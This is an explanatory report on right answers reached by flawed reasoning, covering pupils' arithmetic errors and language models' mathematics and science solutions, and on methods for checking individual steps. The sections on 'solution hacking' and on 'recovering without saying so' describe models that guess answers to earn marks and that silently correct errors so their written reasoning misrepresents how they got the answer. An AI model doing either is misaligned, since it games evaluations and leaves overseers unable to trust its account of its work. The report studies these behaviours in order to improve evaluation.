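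Suppose a pupil answers −5 + 6 with 11. The pupil must have added the sizes, 5 and 6, and could then have used the sign of the number that is larger in size, used the sign of the second number, or always made the answer positive. If the pupil then answers 7 + (−9) with 16, only the third explanation fits, because the first two would give −16. Under that rule, the pupil should answer −3 + (−4) with 7, and does.

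Tatsuoka and colleagues gave a 64-item test to 127 eighth-graders who had just completed three weeks of lessons on the subject. According to Yamamoto (1983), in *Derivation and Test of Predictions of a Discrete Latent State Model*, the test had sixteen item types with four parallel items each. In the largest effect they mention, denying credit for false corrects (right answers reached by wrong procedures) would change 27 of the 64 items from right to wrong, lowering the score by 42 percentage points.

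Two pupils' answers show why the rule matters. One pupil did all seven types of addition correctly but got all nine types of subtraction wrong by changing the minus to a plus without reversing the sign of the second number. The other always added the sizes and took the sign of the larger number, which Tatsuoka and colleagues describe as one of the most common errors in signed-number arithmetic. This pupil got −10 for −6 + 4 and 14 for 8 − 6, but was right whenever the problem was equivalent to adding two numbers with the same sign, as in −14 + (−5) or 9 − (−7).

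The two pupils have similar scores: the first got seven of the sixteen types right and the second got eight. But the first has learned addition completely and needs to correct one step in subtraction, while the second does not know when to subtract the sizes. If right answers reached by wrong procedures did not count, the first pupil would score much higher than the second.

Adding the sizes is the correct method for −14 + (−5), so the second pupil did nothing wrong in that problem. Taking the mark away is fair if the test is meant to measure signed-number arithmetic in general, but not if it is meant to measure the ability to solve this kind of problem.

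Rescoring also assumes that a pupil follows one rule throughout. Tatsuoka and colleagues gave a computerised diagnostic test to 180 seventh-graders, and quite a few switched rules, some from a wrong rule to the right one and others from the right rule to a wrong one. The researchers also found that pupils taught by different methods made different kinds of errors, so a list of rules from one school may not fit another.

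### What the answers alone cannot show

Many pupils' errors do not match any known bug. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) says that systems such as BUGGY had failed to diagnose about half of the children they analysed. Collins's figures are more favourable, but the program still found no pattern for a third of the pupils who lacked a correct procedure.

Orey suggests several reasons. Some pupils learn during the test. In an earlier study of subtraction, two of the 51 test papers came from pupils who changed their procedure partway through without help. A program that looks for one consistent procedure may classify such pupils as random. Others invent their own methods, which can look senseless to anyone who sees only the answers. In the earlier study, the researchers found the pupils' worksheets crucial because the crossed-out digits showed where they had borrowed.

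Orey gave five eight-year-olds a written subtraction test, then interviewed each of them while they solved problems with numbers, coins and bundles of toothpicks, to find out what a conversation would add. One girl, Kate, got half of the twenty written problems wrong. On three of them she treated 0 − N as N. When she met a zero in the interview a few days later, she wrote 0 instead. A program that had only the written test could have recorded the first habit, but not that she had no settled way to deal with zeros.

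Some of Kate's other right answers also reflected less understanding than they seemed to. When asked how many tens and ones are in 52, she immediately said five tens and two ones. But she could not work out how many dimes there might be in 76 cents in dimes and pennies. When Orey asked which number has five tens and sixteen ones, she wrote 516 and read it as "five-hundred sixteen". She had probably answered the first question by reading off the two digits, without understanding that ten ones make a ten.

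In twelve of her thirteen wrong answers, another girl, Jan, borrowed without reducing the column she had borrowed from. An error-pattern program could describe this regular mistake well, but it could not have shown that she guessed "maybe 2" when Orey asked how many tens there are in 52.

An interviewer's remarks can change a child's answer. Orey asked Kate whether five dimes or 45 pennies would buy more, and she correctly chose the dimes, but she changed her mind when Orey pointed out how many pennies there were. An interviewer can also lead a child to a right answer in this way. With only five children, four of whom Orey had chosen for their error patterns, the study can't show how often an interview would change a diagnosis. Orey found no clear connection between the two methods and recommended using both. Orey and Burton later judged the interviews more appropriate for diagnosis.

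Interviewing every student takes a lot of time, so some written tests require a reason along with the answer. In a *two-tier* item, students choose an answer and then a reason for it, and get credit only if both are right. With four answers and four reasons, a student who guesses both has a one in sixteen chance of getting credit, instead of one in four for guessing the answer alone. In three-tier items, students also rate how sure they are, which helps to separate guesses from firm beliefs. In four-tier items, they do this separately for the answer and the reason. An ordinary multiple-choice test such as the Force Concept Inventory, which physics teachers use to test understanding of force and motion, records only the chosen answer. Its wrong options reflect common misconceptions, but a student can still pick the right option for a bad reason.

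Asking pupils for a reason does not expose every wrong procedure. Pupils who always take the smaller digit from the larger can truthfully say that they solved 58 − 23 by taking 3 from 8 and 2 from 5, and a pupil who understands borrowing would say the same. Benny was sure of his reason for his answer to .7 × .5, and it was a good one: each number had one decimal place, so the answer had to have two. He gave the same reason for .3 + .4, but his answer there was wrong, so the mistake was visible without asking him to explain.

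## Wrong steps behind right answers in mathematics and science

In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) read solutions to 100 competition problems written by Minerva, a model that Google trained on mathematical and scientific text. They estimated that about 8% of its right answers rested on wrong or incomplete reasoning, with a higher share for harder problems. Minerva is long obsolete, but flawed reasoning still becomes more common as problems get harder.

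### Shortcuts in place of a derivation

The steepest rise concerns the shortcuts that Ren and colleagues call solution hacking. They use three tests to decide whether a solution is a hack:

- The shortcut replaces a step that the problem is meant to test. Guessing an incidental value does not count.
- The shortcut avoids the skill in question. Using a different method from the reference solution is not enough.
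- The working does not establish the answer. At most, it shows that a candidate fits some of the conditions.

In one chemistry example from Ren and colleagues, a model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It retrieved thallium sulphate from memory, calculated that this salt is 81% thallium, and stopped without checking thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%). The arithmetic and the answer were right, but the working would have looked the same if the carbonate had also come to 81%. In a similar problem whose solution Ren and colleagues accept as clean, the model first turned the data into an equation for the unknown masses. It then tried iron and used the equation to rule out the other metals.

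The table shows how often a panel of AI judges flagged a solution as a hack.

| Problems | All subjects | Mathematics | Physics | Chemistry | All subjects, strongest models only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook and easy school problems | 2.2% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Olympiad-level problems | 28.3% | 38.3% | 15.9% | 32.5% | 16.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions | 37.4% | 41.3% | 26.9% | 39.4% | 26.3% |

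Part of the rise comes from the mix of models. Only strong models attempted the easy problems, while the other two rows pool eleven models, including the older GPT-4.1. The rise is smaller but still large in the last column, which includes only the strongest version in each model family.

These are percentages of all solutions, right or wrong, so they measure how often models take shortcuts, not how often they get undeserved marks. On the two harder sets, the panel flagged between 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 44.1% (GPT-4.1) of right answers, with the other nine models between 11% and 29%. GPT-4.1 took shortcuts in 60% of its solutions, but only about 7% of those shortcut solutions reached the right answer. Its 44.1% is high mainly because it had few right answers of any kind.

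The form of the answer seems to matter as well as the difficulty of the question. The panel flagged 42% of solutions to the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, but only 16% on PHYBench, a hard physics benchmark whose answers are formulas. Ren and colleagues tentatively explain the gap by noting that a whole number or the name of a compound is easier to guess and check than a formula.

The kind of shortcut varies by subject. In physics, about two-thirds were guessed formulas. One model that could not derive the shape of a hanging elastic rope wrote that it remembered the curve was a parabola and added a two-line justification. In chemistry, 60% were guessed answers. In mathematics, about a quarter were searching, listing candidates and extrapolating from a few cases, compared with at most 7% in the other two subjects. One model listed the first six terms of a sequence (1, 3, 4,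 6, 8 and 9), guessed a general formula based on the golden ratio, and checked that it fitted.

Ren and colleagues tested the AI judges' reliability by having experts with doctorates label 300 solutions without seeing the AI verdicts. The experts found hacks in 35.2% of them. The researchers had deliberately included many suspicious solutions, so this figure does not estimate how common hacks are. The panel of AI judges agreed with the experts in 75.4% of cases. It missed 39% of the hacks that the experts found and flagged 17% of the solutions that they considered clean.

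Ren and colleagues conclude that their rates are lower bounds, because the panel made more misses than false alarms. But with these error rates, the panel would undercount hacks only if more than about 30% of solutions were hacks. If 20 of 100 solutions were hacks, it would catch about 12 of them and wrongly flag about 13 clean solutions, for a total of 25 or 26. On the easy problems, the panel flagged so few solutions that its false alarm rate there must have been far below 17%.

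Separate evidence suggests that the overall rates are too low. Ren and colleagues used the experts' verdicts to correct an earlier AI judge's rates for three strong models, and the estimates rose from 31% to about 37% in mathematics, 13% to 22% in physics and 21% to 38% in chemistry. They report no such correction for right answers alone, so those rates could be too high or too low.

### Shortcuts and miscalculations

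Shortcuts such as guessing don't always involve false statements, and an honest derivation can contain several. Ren and colleagues ran an AI step checker, which looks for incorrect steps, on 226 solutions with right answers. It found nothing wrong in 14.7% of the solutions with shortcuts and flagged errors in 53.0% of those without. The checker may be too strict, but counting shortcuts clearly identifies different solutions than counting errors does. The rates in the table are therefore a poor measure of how often models miscalculate and still get the right answer.

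One objection to the whole category is that search can be a legitimate method, which Ren and colleagues accept in principle. They allow a solver to test candidate roots if the method is accepted and covers all the possibilities, and to split a problem into cases if the cases are complete. Someone has to judge which step a question is meant to test, because this isn't clear from the question and its answer alone. That judgement can be strict, as in their example of the six consecutive primes, where the model's search did prove its answer. The search is good enough for a user who needs the primes, but an examiner who wants to know whether the model understands number theory learns less from it than the mark suggests.

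Ren and colleagues also tested whether the models could have derived the answers they had guessed. They told three strong models not to use shortcuts and allowed them to decline a problem. Under the strictest of four prompts, the share of solutions with shortcuts fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and the share of right answers fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. The share of right answers without shortcuts also fell slightly, from 34.7% to 31.3%. Ren and colleagues argue that this figure would have risen if the models had been able to derive the guessed answers.

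The result is consistent with their argument but does not prove it, because the strict prompt also made models give up on problems they could solve. In physics, where the models had rarely gained marks from shortcuts, right answers without shortcuts fell from 26.7% to 20.9%. On Olympiad-level mathematics, a milder prompt raised the figure from 51.9% to 56.2%, so the models could apparently derive some of the answers they would otherwise have guessed.

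### What the errors do

Yeadon and colleagues counted false steps rather than shortcuts. For an experiment on AI graders, they collected 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, written by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 154 solutions with right answers, 24 contained a false step. The researchers then sorted these 24 by how the false step affected the argument.

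| Role of the false step | Solutions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model repaired it, or made it while exploring an approach | 8 | The model says that a quantity called the Choi rank is 1, later calculates its true value, and uses the right bound |
| It concerned a side claim | 7 | The model misdescribes the phase of a wave when the question asks only for its amplitude |
| It was a numerical or algebraic error that did not change the answer | 7 | The same wrong factor appears twice and drops out |
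| It broke the argument for the answer | 2 | The model counts values in a spectrum correctly for a wrong reason |

In 15 of the 24 solutions, the final derivation did not use the false step. These solutions are untidy, but most would probably satisfy a physicist who wanted to know whether the model could solve the problem.

The two solutions with broken arguments are more troubling. In the violin question, the model gave the right direction for the wrong quantity. The other question, which asks how many values lie below 14, comes from a theory with an extra dimension of space. A field in such a theory can take only certain values, called eigenvalues, just as a string can vibrate only at certain frequencies. The correct answer is three, because the eigenvalues below 14 are zero, about 11.79 and about 11.85.

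The model reached three by a different route. It treated a "partner" equation, which a symmetry links to the original one, as a shifted copy of the original, and concluded that every non-zero eigenvalue must occur exactly twice. It then used a wrong frequency in its calculation. It counted zero once and the first non-zero value twice, which makes three.

The claim about pairs is false, but the answer was still right at the threshold used. A threshold of 11.8 would have exposed the error, because the right answer would then be two, and the model's rule can only give an odd count. The rule counts zero once and everything else in pairs. The model also used the wrong frequency, and Yeadon and colleagues do not report what it would have answered with only one of the two errors corrected.

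Their labels record only the first false step in each solution, so later errors that offset each other go unrecorded. A solution with a harmless slip in step 3 might also contain errors in steps 7 and 9 that cancel, and it would still count as a harmless slip.

The total of 24 is uncertain too. Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions, and two AI models debated the labels for all 237. For the solutions that both procedures covered, they agreed 79.3% of the time on whether there was an error. The lead author settled the disagreements and set the label himself for 16 of the 24 solutions. The labelling also relied on the correct answers, which Yeadon and colleagues say could make subtle errors behind right answers easier to miss.

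### Following errors to the answer

Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) looked for errors throughout the working in *ReasoningFlow*. They split 1,260 traces into about 248,000 short steps and used AI models to link each step to the earlier steps it relied on. For problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, an AI judge then decided whether each reasoning step was valid. The links let them check whether an invalid step led to a final answer and whether that answer was right.

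In three models trained to reason at length (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-oss-120B), 79.6% of the errors did not lead to a final answer, 14.4% led to a wrong answer, and 6.0% led to a right one. Of the errors that did lead to a final answer, about three in ten led to a right one.

Errors often go unused because these models try several approaches and check their work. On average, they checked a recent step 19 times per trace and rechecked a complete answer only six times. When a model explicitly corrected an earlier step, the share of valid steps rose from 64% to 84%. The models used 20% of the corrected versions to reach a right answer, but only 5% of the originals.

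The 6.0% figure is a share of errors, not of right answers. A single long trace can contain dozens of errors, so the figure is not comparable with Minerva's 8% or with the 24 out of 154 in physics. It also combines several cases, because an error that leads to a right answer may have been absorbed by a later step, silently repaired, or offset by another error.

The links are imperfect, and a missing link can make an error look unused when the answer depends on it. Lee and colleagues compared the automatic links with links people drew by hand and found agreement of 0.65, where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.87 when people started from the automatic links and corrected them, but people who start from a draft may leave some of its mistakes in place. The finding that most errors go unused would probably hold with better links, but the exact split between 79.6%, 14.4% and 6.0% might change.

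### Six types of false positive

Mang and colleagues asked why each flawed solution had still reached the right answer. They started with 680 solutions to 170 mathematics problems, written by Qwen3-4B, a small model they had trained by rewarding right final answers. An AI model proposed categories, and four people with advanced training in mathematics checked and revised them.

| Type | What the model does | Count |
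|---|---|---|
| Neglected operational preconditions | Divides by *x* without checking that *x* is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Finds the wrong list of numbers, but their squares have the right sum | 22 |
| Inductive overgeneralisation | Tests a rule for 1, 2 and 3, and declares it true for every number | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writes the right expression after steps that do not lead to it | 21 |
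| Unverified assumptions | Assumes that the largest triangle is equilateral, which happens to be true | 18 |
| Outcome irrelevance | Rounds too early, but the question asks for only one decimal place | 15 |

One solution can belong to several types. In an example from Mang and colleagues, the model had to find all pairs of functions *f* and *g* that satisfy an equation. After two failed attempts, it suddenly proposed the right pair, *f*(*n*) = *n* and *g*(*n*) = 1 (a miracle step), and tested it only for *n* = 1 (an inductive overgeneralisation). Then, while arguing that there were no other solutions, it misread *f*²(*n*), which means *f*(*f*(*n*)), as the square of *n*. This mistake did not affect the answer, so it counts as outcome irrelevance.

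The three types that involve an unchecked condition, an unproved generalisation or an unproved assumption account for 73 of the 131 entries, or 56%. The main fault in these solutions is usually a missing argument rather than a false statement. Often the solution needs only that argument added, which would leave the answer unchanged.

Mang and colleagues put offsetting errors and harmless slips in the same category, outcome irrelevance. Some offsetting errors may also fall under numerical coincidence, for example when a model counts one wrong item and leaves out a correct one. The two categories contain 37 entries, or 28% of the total, but Mang and colleagues do not report how many involve two errors.

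One of their examples appears to contain offsetting errors, although they mention only one. It uses the geometric transformation that an earlier model undid twice instead of six times. The transformation reflects a point in the *x*-axis, moves it up by 2 and reflects it in the *y*-axis, so it turns (*x*, *y*) into (−*x*, 2 − *y*). A later model, trained with rewards for sound reasoning, correctly proved that applying the transformation twice changes nothing, and gave the right answer, (−7, −1). It then checked this answer by applying the transformation six times.

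The first two applications were right and returned the point to (−7, −1). In the third, the model wrote (7, 1) instead of (7, 3), as if it had forgotten to move the point up. In the fourth, it should have got (−7, 1) from (7, 1) but wrote (−7, −1), again as if it had forgotten that step. The two errors cancelled, the last two applications were right, and the check succeeded.

Correcting only the first slip, while still omitting the upward move in the next application, makes the check end at (−7, −3). Correcting only the second makes it end at (−7, 1). The check would fail in both cases, so on this reading the slips pass the single-repair test for offsetting errors. But the model had already calculated that the point returns to (−7, −1) after every second application. It may have just written down that value, which would mean it silently corrected the first slip. The written steps do not show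 which happened, but the answer did not depend on the check in either case.

### Stronger models on selected problems

All 131 entries come from one small model. To see whether stronger models make similar mistakes, Mang and colleagues gave each model one attempt at each of 32 questions. They chose questions that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. Because the set is meant to provoke false positives, the results do not estimate how common they are in general.

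| Model | Right answers out of 32 | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 29 | 4 (14%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (thinking) | 26 | 11 (42%) |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 (48%) |

These models date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. The figure for o4-mini may also be too high, because the model often left out steps and the annotators could not always tell whether its reasoning was sound.

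The examples that Mang and colleagues describe are mostly gaps. One question asks how many pairs of positive numbers *a* and *b* satisfy

(1 + 2*a*)(2 + 2*b*)(2*a* + *b*) = 32*ab*.

Claude found a pair that works by trial, tried a few others that failed, and concluded that it was the only one. That is correct, but a few failed attempts cannot rule out infinitely many other pairs. A proof can use the fact that the sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, with equality only when the numbers are the same. Applying this to each of the three brackets shows that the left side is at least 32*ab*. The two sides are equal only if 1 = 2*a*, 2 = 2*b* and 2*a* = *b*, so *a* = 1/2 and *b* = 1.

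On the same question, GPT-5 ignored a case in which a denominator could be zero, and o4-mini made a mistake in substituting one variable for another. Only o4-mini's mistake is a false step that another error could offset, and Mang and colleagues do not explain how the model still reached the right answer.

### Recovering without saying so

In most of these studies, researchers had to judge afterwards how an error had affected the answer. A simpler task leaves less room for interpretation. In *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024) asked the model Llama-3-8B to calculate 3*x*, then 2*y*, then 3*x* + 2*y*, where *x* and *y* were whole numbers below 100,000. The model was right 80% of the time on the first calculation, 98% on the second and 42% on the third. An earlier result was wrong and the final one right in only 1.2% of all cases.

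That is about 3% of the right final answers. The model made a mistake in one of the first two calculations in 20 to 22% of cases, and it reached the right sum in only about one in eighteen of those.

This share is small, but it is too large to be explained by random errors that happen to cancel. The sum can be almost any number up to 500,000, so a second random error would almost never undo the first. Ton and colleagues do not investigate these cases, but there are two likely explanations. The errors may be related, or the model may have calculated the sum directly from *x* and *y* without showing it. As with 47 + 38, correcting the earlier result and having the model add again would show which explanation is right.

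Silent recovery was common enough in earlier models for researchers to study it by experiment. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) took correct solutions to school word problems, changed one number in each and made the model continue from there. They checked by hand that each change would make the final answer wrong if the model carried it through, so a right answer meant that the model had recovered. They counted a recovery as faithful if the model pointed out the error and as unfaithful if it didn't mention it.

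GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B all recovered more often when the wrong number was too large by 101 than when it was too large by 1. With the larger error, GPT-4 pointed out the mistake more often and recovered silently less often, while the other two models' extra recoveries were mainly silent. Telling the models to look out for mistakes led all three to point out more errors and generally reduced silent recovery.

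In another experiment, with GPT-4 alone, Yee and colleagues varied how much evidence the text contained for the right number. In the first condition, the changed number had appeared correctly earlier in the text, so the model could find it there. In the second, the change affected the result of a new calculation, which the model had to redo. In the third, the wrong result also appeared a second time, which made it seem correct. GPT-4 pointed out errors most often in the first condition and least often in the third, while its rate of silent recovery changed much less. Yee and colleagues conclude that different mechanisms produce the two kinds of recovery. The result also fits the idea that a model that recovers silently relies less on the written steps, although they did not examine the model's internal workings.

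Planted errors probably make recovery look easier than it is, because a model that calculated a number correctly can calculate it again after a researcher changes it. A model that made the mistake itself may well repeat it. The same caution applies to the errors that Jia and Mu planted. Recovery was rare in Llama-3-8B's arithmetic, where the errors were the model's own.

### How many could be offsetting errors

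None of these studies reports a single-repair test. Planting an error in a sound solution shows what one error does, but not whether two errors cancel, so it can't replace that test.

The published categories still give a rough idea of how common offsetting errors could be. The table counts every case in which an error may have been one of the steps leading to the right answer and the researchers recorded no correction.

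| Study | Cases that could include offsetting errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yeadon and colleagues | 7 errors that did not change the answer and 2 broken arguments | 6% of right answers |
| Ton and colleagues | Wrong earlier result, right final result | 3% of right answers |
| Lee and colleagues | Errors that led to a right answer | 6% of errors |
| Mang and colleagues | Numerical coincidence and outcome irrelevance | 28% of entries |

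The true shares are probably much smaller, because absorbed errors and silent recoveries are counted in the same groups. The false claim about eigenvalues, which the threshold hid, is one example. But the physics figure is not a strict maximum, since later errors in those solutions were not labelled.

The two cases that come closest to true offsetting are the wrong Jacobi symbol and the forgotten upward move. In both, the model seems to have made the same mistake twice, and the second mistake undid the first. This is consistent with the idea that errors with a shared cause are much more likely to cancel than chance would predict, but two cases are far too few to establish it.

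## Checking the steps instead of the answer

A step checker splits a solution into steps, decides whether each one follows from the question and the earlier steps, and reports the first one that does not. For the solver who got 47 + 38 = 85, it should report the forgotten carry, even though the answer is right.

### How a step check works

Long steps can hide errors from a checker. If the solver writes only "47 + 38 = 85", the checker can't see any errors made in reaching 85. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems for *ProcessBench*, a test for step checkers. The twelve models that wrote the solutions divided them into steps so unevenly that the researchers had another model divide them again. Yeadon and colleagues instead told their models to number the steps and perform one logical operation in each.

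A checker also needs a rule for steps that follow an error. If a solver gets *x* = 2 instead of 3 and then doubles it to 4, the doubling is valid but the result is wrong. Zheng and colleagues consider it debatable whether such steps are correct, so they ask checkers to find only the first error. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a newer and harder test, counts every step that derives from a mistake as wrong.

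A checker that reports only the first error stops at the forgotten carry, and one that rejects every step after that can't single out the misaddition. To find both offsetting errors, a checker has to judge whether each step follows from the solver's own previous values. With no carry, 4 plus 3 is 7, so writing 8 is a second error.

Proving that two errors cancel requires repairing one of them, not just finding both. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) automated something close to the single-repair test. Their model compared its own failed solution with a reference solution, found the first error, replaced that step and continued from there. On 334 problems that the model had failed in all of 128 attempts, it reached the right answer 0.07% of the time when continuing from the faulty step and 1.56% of the time when continuing from the corrected step. The researchers used the method only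 on solutions with wrong answers. To detect offsetting errors, the method would also have to keep the solver's other errors, but the model rewrites everything after the corrected step.

### What each kind of checker needs

| Checker | What it takes in | Main cost | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | Problem, solution and usually a reference solution | Hours of work per solution | Experts disagree about which step is wrong |
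| Language model as judge | Problem and solution, sometimes the reference answer | One or more model calls per solution | It passes false steps or rejects correct ones |
| Trained step scorer | Problem and solution | A large set of labelled steps for training | Bad labels, and problems unlike those in training |
| Problem-specific rubric | Problem, solution and a checklist | A new checklist for every problem | Errors that the checklist omits |
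| Proof assistant | A formal statement and a formal proof | Translation into a formal language | The statement does not match the question |

Researchers measure most other methods of checking steps against human annotation, which is slow. Pandit and colleagues report that annotating 200 solutions, with 1,860 steps in total, took more than 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per solution.

Checking the steps is less certain than a single label suggests, because experts often disagree. Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to three experts with doctoral-level mathematics, and added up to two more until three agreed. They discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts agreed, and they acknowledge that this may have removed some of the hardest cases. Among the solutions they kept for olympiad-level problems from one source, the first three experts agreed on 80% of the error-free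 solutions but only 48% of the flawed ones.

Experts agree more often on whether a solution contains an error than on where the error is. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators marked 18 physics solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether there was an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step, or 64% if a difference of one step counted as agreement. In the main study, the physicists and the AI debaters who labelled the solutions chose the same step in 51% of the cases where both named one, compared with 15% expected by chance. Neighbouring steps were often both defensible choices, so a checker that names a different step from the labelled one may still have found a real fault.

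### Trained step scorers

A *process reward model* is a language model trained to score each step, usually by estimating the probability that the step is correct. The first step that scores below some threshold is reported as the error. How well the model scores steps depends heavily on the labels in its training data.

People can label the steps by hand, as they did for PRM800K, a set of model-written solutions. A cheaper method is to infer the labels from final answers. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) examines a version in which a model completes the solution eight times from each step, and the step counts as correct if any completion reaches the right answer.

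This rule labels a false step "correct" if the model recovers from it in at least one of eight completions. If each completion has a 10% chance of recovering, this happens 57% of the time. The rule also mislabels correct steps in hard problems. If a model succeeds in only 5% of its completions after a correct step, all eight will fail 66% of the time.

For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues selected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers. Experts found false steps in 3.5% of the solutions with right answers to school problems and in 51.8% of those in the hardest set. The table shows how often three scorers of the same size located these false steps. The scorer with combined labels was trained on solutions for which an AI judge and the eight completions gave the same location for the error.

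| Problems | Right answers with a false step | Found: labels from final answers | Found: human labels | Found: combined labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school) | 7 of 200 | 0% | 43% | 43% |
| MATH (competition) | 94 of 500 | 10% | 50% | 68% |
| OlympiadBench | 161 of 500 | 4% | 32% | 48% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 259 of 500 | 1% | 28% | 56% |
| All solutions | 521 of 1,700 | 4% | 33% | 56% |

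The bottom row gives every solution equal weight. Zhang and colleagues instead average the results from the four sets, so the seven school problems count as much as the 259 from Omni-MATH. When every solution counts equally, their largest scorer, which has ten times as many parameters, found 66%.

The scorer trained on labels from final answers caught few false steps, and even fewer when the final answer was right. On the MATH problems, its results imply that it caught 21% of the false steps in solutions with wrong answers and 10% of those in solutions with right ones. For the scorer trained on human labels, the figures are 48% and 50%, so the final answer made almost no difference.

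A common test of scorers hides this weakness because it also grades only outcomes. The scorer picks the best of eight solutions, and researchers check only the final answer of the one it picked. Zhang and colleagues found that a scorer trained on labels from final answers did slightly better on this test than one trained on human labels, at 65.9% against 64.9%. On ProcessBench it did far worse, at 40.1 against 56.5. The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean of how often a scorer correctly locates the error in a flawed solution and how often it passes a clean one, so a scorer that passes everything gets zero.

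Step scorers have also fallen behind newer models. The large scorer from Zhang and colleagues reached 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 on Hard2Verify, whose solutions come from stronger models and mostly answer open-ended questions. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that smaller, newer general models already outperform this scorer, and that replacing it is expensive. Its makers used 860,000 training examples, and labelling another such dataset took an estimated 17 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a scorer trained on cheaper, inferred step labels still did very badly on ProcessBench, and the best overall result came from a scorer with large-scale step labels.

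### Scoring what a step adds

Ton and colleagues avoid step labels in a different way. They train a supervisor model to predict the right answer *Y* from the working so far, and score each step by how much it improves the prediction:

gain of step *t* = log *p*(*Y* | steps 1 to *t*) − log *p*(*Y* | steps 1 to *t* − 1).

If a step raises the predicted probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.4, its gain is log 2, or about 0.69 with natural logarithms. If the step instead lowers the probability to 0.1, the gain is −0.69. Ton and colleagues assume that a correct step gives the supervisor information about the answer and a false one does not.

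An outcome-trained scorer predicts whether the solver will end up with the right answer. If a solver makes a mistake on an easy problem but recovers from such mistakes nine times in ten, the scorer can correctly estimate a 90% chance of success both before and after the mistake. Its score never falls, so it accepts the step. But the false step doesn't help reveal the right answer, so the step's information gain should be zero or negative.

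Ton and colleagues compared both methods with the human labels in PRM800K. The outcome-trained scorer gave almost the same average probability to false steps (0.734) and correct ones (0.744), while the average information gain was 0.058 for false steps and 0.168 for correct ones. With a threshold for each method, information gain caught 84% of the false steps and the outcome-trained scorer caught 55%. But information gain also flagged 37% of the correct steps, compared with 18% for the scorer, so part of its advantage came from flagging more steps. On this balanced set of steps, overall accuracy was 74% for information gain and 69% for the scorer.

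The other experiments mostly show a different fault: outcome-trained methods penalize correct steps. In one experiment, a model always multiplied wrongly and subtracted correctly, but every solution with a wrong answer also contained a subtraction. The outcome-trained scorer learned to give low scores to subtraction as well as multiplication.

Information gain can miss the second of two offsetting errors. After the forgotten carry in 47 + 38, a supervisor model should assign a lower probability to the answer 85. When the solver then writes 8 in the tens column, that probability should rise again, so the measure would flag the first error but give the second a high score. A sudden jump to the right answer after useless working would also get a high score. The method needs the right answer and a separately trained supervisor, so it can help evaluate a model on problems with known answers but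 can't check an answer when the right one is unknown.

### Language models as judges

A general language model can judge steps without special training. The evaluator gives it the problem and the solution and asks for the first false step. Zhou and colleagues describe two ways such judges fail. In one case, a solver simplified (*x* − 16 + 100) − 25 to *x* + 44 instead of *x* + 59, and the judge repeated the wrong result without recalculating. In another, the judge rejected a correct step because of how the solver had read a rectangle's dimensions from a diagram. The researchers could make the judge stricter by altering its internal activations, but it then also rejected more solutions with no false steps.

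Leniency seems to be the more common fault. On Hard2Verify, the weaker judges marked nearly every step as correct. GPT-5, the best judge in that 2025 comparison, scored 89.5 when it only had to separate error-free solutions from flawed ones, and 69.7 when it had to identify the first error. The human experts also found it easier to tell that a solution was flawed than to locate the error.

Evaluators can try to make a judge more careful by having it examine one step at a time. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on olympiad solutions, with the whole solution still visible to the judge. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge, the F1 score for finding unsound solutions rose from 75.9% to 83.4%. F1 combines the share of unsound solutions that the judge catches with the share of its flags that are justified. The starting score was weaker than it looks, because about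 60% of the solutions to problems with a definite answer were unsound, and flagging all of those solutions would score about 75%.

Yeadon and colleagues also had models judge one step at a time, but hid the later steps. The models did slightly worse this way than when they saw the whole solution. One reason is that false alarms accumulate. A judge that wrongly rejects 3% of correct steps will reject 26% of error-free ten-step solutions.

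A judge that sees the earlier steps can also inherit their errors. In one example, the question states that *x*/(3*x* − 7) = 2/5. The solver copies the fraction as 3/5, miscalculates to get 5*x* = 9*x* − 20, and concludes that *x* = 5. The last step does follow from the one before it, so a judge may accept it. You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, designed a method called ARES to prevent this. It works as follows:

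1. ARES starts with only the statements given in the question.
2. For each step, a language model estimates the probability that the step follows from the statements kept so far.
3. ARES keeps the step as a premise with that probability, and otherwise drops it.
4. It repeats the whole run many times and averages the estimates for each step.

ARES rarely keeps a false step to support a later one, so *x* = 5 gets a low score. But it needs at least ln(2*m*/δ)/(2ε²) runs to bring the scores of all *m* steps within ε of their true values with probability 1 − δ. For ten steps, an error of at most 0.1 and 90% confidence, it needs 265.

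You et al. report that their method achieved an F1 score of 90.3% on very long artificial chains of reasoning, 27.6 points above the next best method. The advantage is smaller or absent elsewhere. On PRMBench, a set of mathematics solutions with planted errors, an ordinary judge matched their method with one language model and outperformed it with another.

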